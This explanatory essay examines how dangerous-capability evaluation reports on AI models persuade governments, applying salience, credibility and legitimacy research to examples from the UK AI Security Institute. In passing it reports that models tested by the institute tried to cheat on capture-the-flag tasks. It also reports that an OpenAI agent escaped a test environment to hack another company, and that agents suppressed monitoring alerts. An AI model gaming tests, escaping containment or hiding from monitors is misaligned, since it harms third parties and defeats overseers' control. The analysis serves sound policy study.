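# What makes a dangerous-capability evaluation report persuasive to a government

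## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation report, and which officials use it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. An evaluation report is a document or briefing that explains what the test found and what follows from it. Developers, the companies that train the models, usually publish one when they release a model. State institutes and independent organisations also write them. Governments read them because they have few other ways to learn what a new model can do. Research on environmental assessments suggests that officials judge such documents by whether they are relevant to a decision (salience), technically sound (credibility) and fairly produced (legitimacy).

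The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, the first state body for evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, in November 2023. Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The department wanted testing inside the state mainly because most evaluations took place within the companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and because tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. The department wanted it to serve as an early warning system, so its reports have an effect only if an official with the power to act uses them.

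After a year, the institute had tested 16 models. In *Our First Year*, its leaders, Ilott and Leung, described the results as a basis for governments to decide "if, when and how to intervene". By then, ten such bodies had formed an international network. The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its US counterpart, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in 2026, had a troubled year.

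### From a feared harm to a claim about the world

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a good case to follow from start to finish. It covers a model that the developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The feared harm was that a model could break into an organisation's network on its own. Someone has to choose which harm to test for, because the 2023 plan also listed damage to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control, and each calls for different tests.

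The testers then need tasks that represent the harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, which tests one skill in isolation, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. In a cyber range, the model must work step by step through a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of a corporate network. The range resembles a real attack more closely than a CTF does, but AISI starts its ranges with the attacker already having access to the network, and leaves out active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm.

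The next part is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. A model can fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too few tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the range, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (fixed sets of graded tasks), with token limits roughly ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity and several other fields. Newer models reached higher scores when the limits were high, so a test with a low fixed limit may understate the latest models' abilities more than it did those of earlier models.

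How much effort is enough depends on which attacker the testers have in mind, and developers do not always say which. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that one company promised several elicitation techniques in its policy but had not shown why these would match a real threat actor's efforts.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Even these scores depend on someone's decision about what counts as success, including whether a flag counts when the model got it by breaking the task's rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another AISI study tried to do this. Jo and Wilson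 (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of ability is an inference that presupposes a theory of what being able to do the task means.

A minister can learn very little from a score like 22 out of 32, so testers sometimes compare it with the time a human would need for the same work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones". Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. The testers timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. The testers also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, which they say understates what the models can do.

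The other yardstick, also chosen by people, is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a government has said in advance that further precautions are due. Under the company policy mentioned above, the company runs preliminary tests first. If these cannot rule out a hazardous ability, it runs deeper tests to see whether the model has met the threshold.

The last part of the report is a claim about the real world. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. This is a lower bound, as AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, AISI did not conclude that it was bad at industrial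 attacks. A newer version of the same model later completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts.

Two organisations can also draw different claims from much the same progress. AISI had earlier found that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it judged that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that the latest models were in line with long-term trends, and gave a software-engineering benchmark as its example. Both may be right about the trends they describe, but an official will feel more urgency on hearing that progress is faster than expected than on hearing that it is on schedule.

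Inferring real-world behaviour from test results is the weakest step in an evaluation report's argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem the "evaluation gap" and warns that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Tests can overstate or understate a model's ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes models that excel at a test without having the underlying ability, and models that fail for incidental reasons.

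### Uplift studies

An uplift study tests how much a model could help someone do something dangerous by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together simulate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time.

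In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

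The headline result is best read as showing that the trial was too small to tell whether the models helped, though an official could also take it to mean that they did not help or helped only a little. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is evidence against a very large effect, but only for novices using models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

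Trials on this scale are slow, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes evaluations with representative numbers of human participants as uncommon. Some researchers instead use tasks that can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 novices from outside the sciences and 47 with a technical background did written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. These tasks don't test the manual skill that made the laboratory work hard.

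### Who writes the reports

The developer has the most information, including the model's inner workings, the training data, the unreleased versions and the records of what its AI agents did inside the company. It reports its own tests in a system card, the public document that accompanies a release, and decides how much to include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with certain outside bodies, including national institutes.

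A government institute can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and attacks, which companies and charities cannot do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has close ties to intelligence and security officials. According to its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. The institute can still learn only as much about a model as the developer's grant of access allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo, an outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

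Independent evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, hold no state secrets and often have only "black-box" access, so they can question the model and read its output but cannot examine its internal workings. Their advantage is that they use methods the developer did not choose, which Charnock and colleagues argue can expose blind spots in a company's own testing. Other testers can also check their own results against this work. For example, AISI found that its estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing was close to METR's figure for software work, a doubling every 4.2 months.

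### Who reads them

The readers have different powers, and so need different things from the same pages.

| Reader | The decision at hand |
|---|---|
| Minister | Whether to intervene at all, pay for defences or seek new powers |
| Financial or other regulator | Whether supervised firms must prepare for a new threat, or whether a developer has met its duties |
| Security agency | What to warn about, and what to tell organisations to do now |
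| Legislator | Which duties and thresholds to write into law |
| Prosecutor | Whether a developer has broken existing law, and what to ask a court to order |

A security agency could use the Mythos Preview report as written. It ended with advice on software updates, access controls and logging, and pointed readers to the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on these topics. A regulator in the European Union has the less clear-cut task of deciding whether outside evaluators had "appropriate" access, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

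Prosecutors can use a company's own publications as evidence against it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's publications, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and to take the profits from any it finds unlawful. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident.

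The case also shows that prosecutors may receive little information from a developer. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. A developer that expects prosecutors to read its evaluation reports has a reason to write less in them.

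### Levels of uptake

Uptake, the use that a government makes of a report, comes in degrees. Officials may notice a report, cite it, discuss it, change a decision because of it or change a rule because of it. Scholars have long measured research use on similar scales. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) used a six-stage scale to ask Canadian social scientists what had become of their work over five years. Of 1,229 respondents, 33% said practitioners had applied their results, the highest stage, and 29% had not passed their results on. Users' receptivity predicted progress at each of the first five stages, while the choice of research methods helped only at the first. These are researchers' accounts of their own influence, in another field and from 1998, so they are weak evidence at most for AI evaluators.

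*Knowledge in process?* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010) presents the ladder alongside an older division into instrumental use (acting on research), conceptual use (understanding a subject better because of it) and symbolic use (justifying a position held for other reasons). Symbolic use has no obvious rung on the ladder. A minister who quotes an evaluation to support a bill already in draft has cited it, but it may have persuaded nobody. Officials can also refer to research to delay a decision or deflect criticism, which *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies* summarises as the policy scholar Carol Weiss's "tactical" model.

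Even when officials cite a report sincerely, the citation doesn't show whether the report caused them to act. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states pressed OpenAI after the hack of Hugging Face. Their letter of 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites the interim technical report by Hugging Face, the victim, alongside stories from Reuters and a technology site. OpenAI had itself announced the incident two weeks earlier. Without the technical report, the states might have written the same letter, a vaguer one, or none.

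Showing that a report persuaded a government requires knowing what the government would have done without it. Incidents, lobbying and party politics usually influence officials in the same weeks, and much of the lobbying happens out of sight. An official's explanation of why they changed their mind would be better evidence than a citation, as would a decision that fits a particular finding so closely that a news story could not have prompted it. Even then, officials may prefer to credit a technical report for a choice they made for political reasons.

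A report can be persuasive without being correct. de Goede and colleagues distinguish a result's scientific validity from its acceptance, which they define as the degree to which a person believes it. A low score from a test with a small token budget could reassure a minister about a model that would do far better with a larger budget. High scores on biology benchmarks could alarm the minister more than the 2025 laboratory trial would justify. Charnock and colleagues call the first error a false negative and the second a false positive. No one can tell from an official's reaction which error, if either, has occurred, because that takes further testing or an incident.

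## What did research on environmental assessments find about influence?

The idea that officials judge technical reports by their salience, credibility and legitimacy comes largely from the Global Environmental Assessment project. A team based at Harvard began the project in the 1990s with researchers from four other institutions. They wanted to know why some large scientific assessments changed how governments dealt with problems such as climate change and acid rain, while others had little visible effect.

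Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to help people make decisions. The best-known assessments are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The team left out private advice to decision makers because earlier work had led them to suspect that its influence depends on very different factors. Their definition covers a published AI evaluation report but not a confidential briefing to a minister.

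### From the report to the process around it

The researchers counted an assessment as influential if it led governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted. At first, they expected to explain most of the differences in influence by the content of the reports and the links between their writers and users. They were especially interested in credibility, and in whether assessors did better working close to the negotiators or at a distance.

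That definition was too narrow, because an assessment can change who takes part in a debate, what they believe or how they define the problem years before any law changes. In Maine and Hawai'i, for instance, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed to longer-term changes in how both states dealt with the issue. The team therefore began to look for changes in the whole "issue domain", the arena in which people with different beliefs and preferences try to deal with a shared problem. This wider definition includes slow effects that a count of new laws would miss. But it also makes researchers more likely to find some influence wherever they look, and makes that influence harder to separate from other changes at the time.

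A review midway through the project produced two propositions, one of which was that assessments are better understood as social processes than as published products. The team concluded that the report had been the wrong focus in almost every case. An assessment begins when a few people decide to do one, and it continues as people collect data, argue over what the data mean and explain the findings after publication. These exchanges affect how people receive the report. They also change people's minds directly, so an official who took part may have learned the main findings long before the report came out.

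This proposition rests on the view that officials often work out what their questions are by talking to experts. A report written without those conversations may answer questions that nobody in government is asking. Clark and colleagues draw on research on decision makers who have little time, rely on rules of thumb and settle for a choice that is good enough. They contrast these decision makers with officials who know exactly what they need to ask and weigh every option carefully, whose questions experts could simply answer in a report.

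### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The other proposition was that even a scientifically sound assessment has influence only if potential users find it salient, credible and legitimate. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains what each involves.

A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will come, so a forecast of the season's total rainfall has little salience. Information can also lack salience because it arrives before an issue is on anyone's agenda or after the decision. The project's standard example of a failure of salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, which was meant to inform the national delegates to the Convention on Biological Diversity. It ran to more than 1,000 pages and involved more than 1,500 scientists, according to *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001). The delegates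 had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen and largely ignored the assessment.

Most users cannot check whether information is technically sound, so they judge its credibility "by proxy". They consider whether the process looked scientific or seemed to serve someone's interests, whether people they regard as experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Open disagreement among experts lowers credibility, which gives opponents of a report's conclusions a reason to publicise any disagreement.

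Users see a process as legitimate only if they believe it took account of the values and concerns of the people it affects. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives, an objection that a reader could make while accepting every figure in a report.

Audiences can differ on whether the same document is salient, credible or legitimate. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with a state's plan for an underground water supply. State officials may trust a survey by the state's geologists because other scientists have reviewed it, while a local landowner distrusts it because the geologists do not know the conditions on that land. The officials may think it fair for the state to set the rules, since it owns the water, while the landowner objects to having had no say. People are also more inclined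 to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do.

The team thought that an assessment had to reach some minimum on all three judgements to have influence, but that reaching it would not guarantee influence. However good an assessment is, officials may still ignore it because they are firmly committed to a policy, think the issue does not deserve their attention or believe that other governments respond only to power.

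Studying cases after the event can't easily refute the claim that all three judgements are necessary, because when officials have ignored an assessment, a researcher who looks for a missing judgement will usually find one. A better test would record what users thought of an assessment before anyone knew whether they would act on it. Clark and colleagues said they were exploring propositions and left the rigorous testing to others, some of whom have since criticised the framework. For instance, *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* argues from more than seventy interviews that the framework mainly reflects how scientists see the matter.

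### What the cases showed

The 2006 book contains nine case studies, which the editors chose for variety. They wanted some assessments whose influence, if any, would show up quickly in international policy, and others whose influence would be local, indirect and slow. Some authors started from an assessment and looked for its effects. Others started from a group of decision makers and asked which assessments, if any, had reached them. The editors also included a few cases that do not concern global assessments, because they allow a close comparison of local institutions. A collection like this can suggest possible explanations, but it cannot show how often each one holds.

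The best-known case is a meeting of climate scientists in Villach, Austria, in October 1985. The International Science Council describes it as a small gathering, chaired by the meteorologist Bert Bolin, to discuss one of the first international assessments of human-caused climate change. Earlier assessments had attracted little attention outside scientific circles. Within three years of the Villach meeting, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and governments had a new advisory body, the IPCC.

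*The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997), a paper written for the project, argues that the scientists at Villach drew a new political conclusion from much the same science as before. They emphasised different facts, saw a new opportunity for international action, and concluded that governments needed to act urgently. Several participants then promoted the findings wherever they could. The usual explanation for Villach's influence is that the scientists reached a consensus that the problem was serious, took account of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, and spoke as an international group.

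They were also lucky in their timing. Governments negotiated an agreement to protect the ozone layer, which raised hopes for other environmental treaties, and the United States had an unusually hot summer in 1988. Franz warns that some of the conditions that shaped the conclusions at Villach may also have put climate change on the political agenda. If so, the meeting partly carried forward a change that was already under way. By the late 1980s, the debate over how to respond had little in common with the Villach group's conclusions.

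Villach is good evidence that a report's scientific content does not determine its influence, because the content changed so little. It is much weaker evidence about what does determine influence, since the participants, their message, their advocacy and the political climate all changed at about the same time. In the same book, Stacy VanDeveer studied acid rain assessments, which gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe over the years. VanDeveer also attributed this largely to changes in the wider political context rather than in the assessments.

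Liliana Andonova's comparison of Poland and Bulgaria comes closer to isolating the effect of the assessment process. The European Union and the World Bank commissioned assessments in both countries, but decision makers in each responded differently. Andonova traced the difference to how the assessors had worked at each stage, from collecting the data to producing the final report. *Doing is Believing*, the project's paper on economic assessments in Eastern Europe, suggests why this might matter. Environmental agreements impose costs on some groups and benefit others, and these conflicting interests make it harder to agree on the facts. A power company that expects to pay for cleaner chimneys has a motive to doubt someone else's estimate of the cost, but finds it harder to dismiss an estimate built from its own data. The commissioning bodies were roughly the same in both countries, but the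 comparison does not control for differences in their economies, politics or administrations, any of which could also have affected the response.

Global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries, and Frank Biermann's chapter investigates why. *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* observes in its account of Indian policymaking that the expert networks that produce these assessments often advertise them as the consensus of "international science". That description is meant to add credibility, but it may not persuade an official who asks whose scientists took part and whose problems they studied. Cash and colleagues quote the project's conclusion that people in developing countries may disregard even a salient and credible assessment if they believe that nobody considered their concerns. India may also have had different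 priorities from richer countries, or less money to act on the assessments' recommendations, and low influence alone does not show which explanation is right.

In another case, individual farmers faced obstacles that better climate science would not remove. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, changes rainfall in many parts of the world, and scientists can often predict it months ahead. Some farmers in Zimbabwe used rainfall forecasts based on these predictions when they decided what to plant, and others did not. Anthony Patt set out to explain the difference. Cash and colleagues summarise research on southern Africa, which found that forecasts reached farmers too late, that farmers did not know how to interpret them, and that some may not have had the means to act on them. Forecasters also struggled to express probabilities in a way that farmers could use. A forecast that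 gives a 60% chance of a dry season will sometimes precede a wet one, and a farmer who took it as a promise of drought may not trust the next one.

### Boundary organisations

The Pacific islands had an organisation to deal with such problems. US government scientists, the universities of Hawaii and Guam, and local water, farming and emergency agencies set up the Pacific ENSO Applications Center in 1994. Its staff met regularly with the people who would use the forecasts, explained El Niño to them and asked what they needed to know. Local managers supplied measurements of rainfall and stream flow, and the scientists built these into their models. They could then predict how rainfall would differ between two sides of an island. Southern Africa had no equivalent. A research institute based in New York had begun to do some of the same work there, but it struggled as a foreign organisation and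 needed closer links with local institutions.

The project's researchers call a body like the Pacific centre a boundary organisation, because it works between researchers and decision makers and answers to both. The scientists' main funder could end the centre's contracts, and local managers could stop cooperating if the forecasts were no use to them. The staff therefore have a reason to take both sides' concerns seriously.

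In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash and his co-authors summarised the work of such bodies as communication, translation and mediation. Communication means regular two-way conversation that starts early enough for users to affect which questions the experts study. Translation means putting each side's language into terms the other understands, such as explaining to a water manager what a probability implies for a reservoir's level. Mediation means settling conflicts over who may take part, which questions come first and which decisions belong to the scientists alone.

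Southwest Nebraska shows how the three fit together. Farmers there draw water from the High Plains aquifer, a vast underground reserve that they have been using up. A local water district and a county extension agent, whose job is to connect university research with farmers, brought several groups together to build a computer model of the aquifer:

- Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat.
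- Federal scientists built the complex parts of the model and had other scientists review them.
- University researchers added economics and crop science.
- District technicians measured the water level in local wells.

The organisers let the farmers influence the questions but left the scientists in control of the methods. Cash and colleagues call this a selectively permeable boundary, which lets users' needs through but should keep out pressure to reach a particular answer. By the late 1990s, local managers in parts of Texas without such an intermediary were ready to regulate pumping, but they lacked the evidence to persuade their voters or to judge which rules would work. Nebraska and Texas differ in many other ways, including their water laws, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

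This work can be done without a separate organisation. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* also recommends placing research scientists inside the agencies that manage land and wildlife, building formal links between those agencies and research institutions, and training conservation professionals for the role.

### When raising one judgement lowers another

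A change that improves an assessment's salience, credibility or legitimacy may damage one of the other two, so assessors cannot simply maximise all three. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) draws attention to the rules that decide who takes part, how the problem is framed and what the assessment covers. Each of these rules can affect salience, credibility and legitimacy.

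If assessors invite officials to help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to those officials, but other readers may suspect that politics has influenced the science. If assessors shut officials out to protect the science, they may end up answering questions that no official has. Inviting more of the affected groups can make the process fairer, but it can also broaden the subject until the report no longer helps the people who first asked for it.

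Scientists at an international centre for maize and wheat research faced this choice when they bred new crops. They kept farmers out of their trials because they feared that involving them would make it impossible to standardise the experiments. Other scientists found the results credible, but farmers received varieties that did not suit local conditions, taste or storage, and felt that nobody had consulted them. The centre later began testing several ways of sharing the work, in which farmers join at some stages of breeding and scientists control others.

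The same step can also raise two or three judgements at once. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, Canadian scientists estimated the number of fish partly from the catches of offshore fleets. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer fish, but the scientists had no comparable way to include those observations. The fishermen thought the assessment was unfair, and it also left out evidence that the stock was in trouble. Including them could have made the estimates fairer and more accurate. The government later opened its assessments to more groups, and Cash and colleagues report that preliminary interviews suggested gains in legitimacy and credibility.

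### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator publishes a report on an AI model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Three audiences each rate the report from 0 to 10 on the three judgements, and an audience will disregard the report if it gives any rating below 5.

| Audience | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Average | Lowest rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | May use it |
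| Banking regulator | 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | Disregards it |
| Foreign government | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 | Disregards it |

The banking regulator trusts the testers and thinks they were fair, but the report does not mention the systems that banks use. The foreign government finds the report relevant and technically excellent, but objects that its own experts were not involved in the work and that the evaluator briefed only the developer's home country. The security agency has mild doubts about everything but no strong objections.

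The two audiences with the higher average rating disregard the report. Because each judgement has a minimum, an audience's lowest rating determines whether it uses the report, and a 9 for credibility cannot make up for a 3 for salience. Averaging across audiences is just as misleading. The report's mean scores are 6 for salience, 8 for credibility and 6 for legitimacy, all above 5, although two of the three audiences will not use it.

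The evaluator could easily work on the wrong improvements. More careful statistics might raise the regulator's rating for credibility from 9 to 10, which would improve the average but change nothing else. A chapter on banking systems, written with the banks' help, might raise salience from 3 to 6 and win the regulator over, even if the banks' involvement lowered its rating for credibility from 9 to 7. But if the banks' involvement also lowered the security agency's rating for credibility from 6 to 4, the report would no longer persuade the agency. A separate annex for the regulator might avoid this, unless the agency objected to that too.

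Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but not where they lie, and that the required level can differ between issues and change over time. For example, the organisers of the first US national assessment of climate change began with regional groups who helped to set the agenda, which served salience and legitimacy, and then moved on to more selective work by experts to strengthen credibility. Even a reader whose ratings all clear the minimum may do nothing. The security agency in the example might lack the budget or legal power to act, or have a more urgent problem.

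### Five lessons for practitioners

Clark and colleagues end their introduction with five pieces of advice for people who produce assessments. They thought their best-supported propositions were clear enough to guide practice, though only tentatively.

1. **"Focus on the process, not the report."** Decisions about whom to consult, and when, come before the writing and may matter more.
2. **Attend to salience and legitimacy as well as credibility.** Scientists tend to put most of their effort into credibility, since it is what their profession rewards.
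3. **Plan for several audiences.** Each has its own decisions to make and its own idea of a fair process, so success with one says little about the next.
4. **Involve the people affected, and work through networks that already exist.** Some of them will need help to contribute or to understand the results, and the project counted building that ability as part of an assessor's job.
5. **Build influence over time.** Users learn whether an organisation's earlier findings were right, and the project found some evidence that assessors improve with practice. The collaboration in Nebraska began in the 1970s and was still developing about three decades later.

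## Has the framework been tested, and does it carry over to AI?

The Harvard team left rigorous testing of the framework to others. Researchers have since studied how the three judgements work in conservation, water and climate projects. Their results support a connection between users' judgements of a report and its influence, but do not establish that a report needs all three. None of these studies looked at AI.

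### Which judgement best predicts influence?

The most direct test concerns ecosystem services, the benefits that people get from nature, such as clean water or flood protection. *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016) examined projects around the world that had produced similar information about these benefits for decision makers, and tested whether salience, credibility or legitimacy predicted several measures of impact. Legitimacy was associated with impact more often than the other two. Posner's dissertation on the same research, *The impact of ecosystem services knowledge on decisions* (2015), describes legitimate knowledge as unbiased and representative of many viewpoints.

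Credibility could matter as much as legitimacy and still be the weaker predictor of impact, because a judgement can predict impact only if it varies from one project to the next. Suppose that decision makers rate ten projects between 7 and 8 for credibility but between 2 and 9 for legitimacy. Legitimacy will probably be the better predictor, even if every project would have failed with a credibility of 3. The projects studied produced similar information, so their credibility ratings may have varied too little to predict impact well. AI evaluators use a wider mix of methods, from multiple-choice questions to laboratory trials, so credibility could vary more between their reports and make more difference to their impact.

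Projects with higher ratings tended to have more impact, but this correlation also can't show that a judgement is necessary, because it could hold even if some projects succeeded with very low ratings.

McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, asked whether the way people organise a study changes how officials judge it. They surveyed over 70 people about 14 policy experiments (temporary field trials of new measures) in the Netherlands, all relevant to adapting to climate change. They divided the experiments into types and made a prediction for each.

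| Type of experiment | Who runs it | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Experts, who give officials the results at the end | Low | High | Moderate |
| Boundary | Officials, scientists and other groups together | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Advocacy | Policy makers who want to promote a chosen policy | High | Low | Low |

The experiments generally had medium to high influence on officials' views, and their design made a noticeable difference. McFadgen and Huitema advise organisers to take particular care to keep an experiment relevant while it runs and to win the community's acceptance. If the technocratic prediction held for AI, an institute that tested a model without asking regulators what they needed to know would produce trusted results that few regulators could use.

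The survey had only about five respondents per experiment. It also measured what officials thought of the experiments rather than what they did afterwards, because too many other things affect a decision. The Dutch study therefore links the design of a study to officials' judgements, while Posner and colleagues link judgements to impact. The two results may not together show that design affects impact, since they come from different kinds of project.

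### The charge of circularity

If a researcher calls a report salient because officials used it, then the claim that officials use only salient reports is true by definition. To test the claim, a researcher has to measure how officials judged a report separately from how they used it. *Understanding the use of ecosystem service knowledge in decision making* (McKenzie, Posner and colleagues, 2014) helps with measuring use. It distinguishes instrumental, conceptual and strategic use, so a researcher can record what people did with information without asking whether they found it relevant.

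Separate measures are not enough if the researcher takes them after the decision. By then, officials have a reason to remember the report's relevance, fairness and flaws in a way that justifies having acted on it or ignored it.

Suppose instead that 100 officials rate an evaluation report when they first read it, and 40 of them give it a low rating on at least one judgement. If none of those 40 acts on the report over the following year, that supports the claim that all three judgements are necessary. If 10 of the 40 act on it, compared with 30 of the other 60, the judgements still predict use (25% against 50%), but a low rating doesn't rule it out. An evaluator that regularly briefs the same officials could run this test with a short questionnaire.

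Even then, a defender of the framework could explain away a contrary result by changing the threshold. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a paper on how climate projections become useful to planners, requires information to be salient, credible and legitimate "enough". If an official acts on a report after rating its legitimacy at 3 out of 10, the defender can reply that 3 was enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to set the minimum before they saw the results.

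### Do these terms describe what officials want?

Researchers do not use the terms consistently. McFadgen and Huitema treat credibility as how much policy makers believe and trust a result. In the paper on climate projections, information is credible if it meets standards that scientists accept. A report can easily meet scientists' standards without convincing a minister. The ambiguity goes back to Cash and colleagues, who defined credibility by scientific standards but observed that most users judge it by other signs.

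The terms have changed meaning again in work on AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls a process legitimate if its participants are experts and other scientists can easily join, and treats legitimacy as one source of a result's credibility. The Harvard team treated expertise as a sign of credibility, and thought legitimacy concerned everyone affected, not just scientists. Two studies could therefore measure much the same thing and still disagree about whether credibility or legitimacy matters more.

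Gemma Dunn and Matthew Laing think the framework mainly reflects scientists' concerns. In *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, they draw on their interviews with policy makers who deal with urban water to propose applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing overlap with salience, which already covers information that arrives too late. Accessibility is a more useful addition, because an official may never find the one relevant paragraph in a long system card.

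However, nothing on the new list corresponds closely to technical soundness or fairness, so a report could be applicable, comprehensive, timely and easy to read, and still be wrong. In *What use is CRELE?*, Tangney (2017) replies that such evidence should not alone determine whether a framework is worth having. Tangney considers the older framework flawed and ambiguous, but thinks it at least points to the right priorities for using evidence in public decisions, and warns of dangers in replacing it with the new one.

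The two sides are partly answering different questions. Dunn and Laing asked policy makers what makes research useful to them, whereas Tangney is also concerned with what ought to count. The interviews are worth taking seriously for predicting whether a minister will act, but there is good reason to keep credibility as a criterion if the aim is for the minister to act on accurate information.

### Influences outside the report

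Other studies point to causes that neither list covers. *Honest advocacy for nature* examines the Lawton Review of England's wildlife sites, which influenced a government white paper on the natural environment. Interviewees credited the rigour of the science, but also a favourable political moment, success stories, good use of language and the economic value the review put on nature. The researchers also counted keywords and found that terms to do with ecosystem services and the economy appeared 64 times in the review and 242 times in the white paper, while mentions of climate change fell from 76 to 59. The government seems to have taken up the parts of the argument that suited it, though keyword counts are a crude measure of emphasis.

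Saarikoski and colleagues (2018), in *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge*, reviewed 22 case studies and found that knowledge about ecosystems played a small role where it challenged established interests. It played a larger role when someone inside the policy process championed it, when people trusted each other and when the methods were open to participants. An AI evaluation that implies a profitable product should be delayed is likely to meet the same resistance, however well its writers do on the three judgements.

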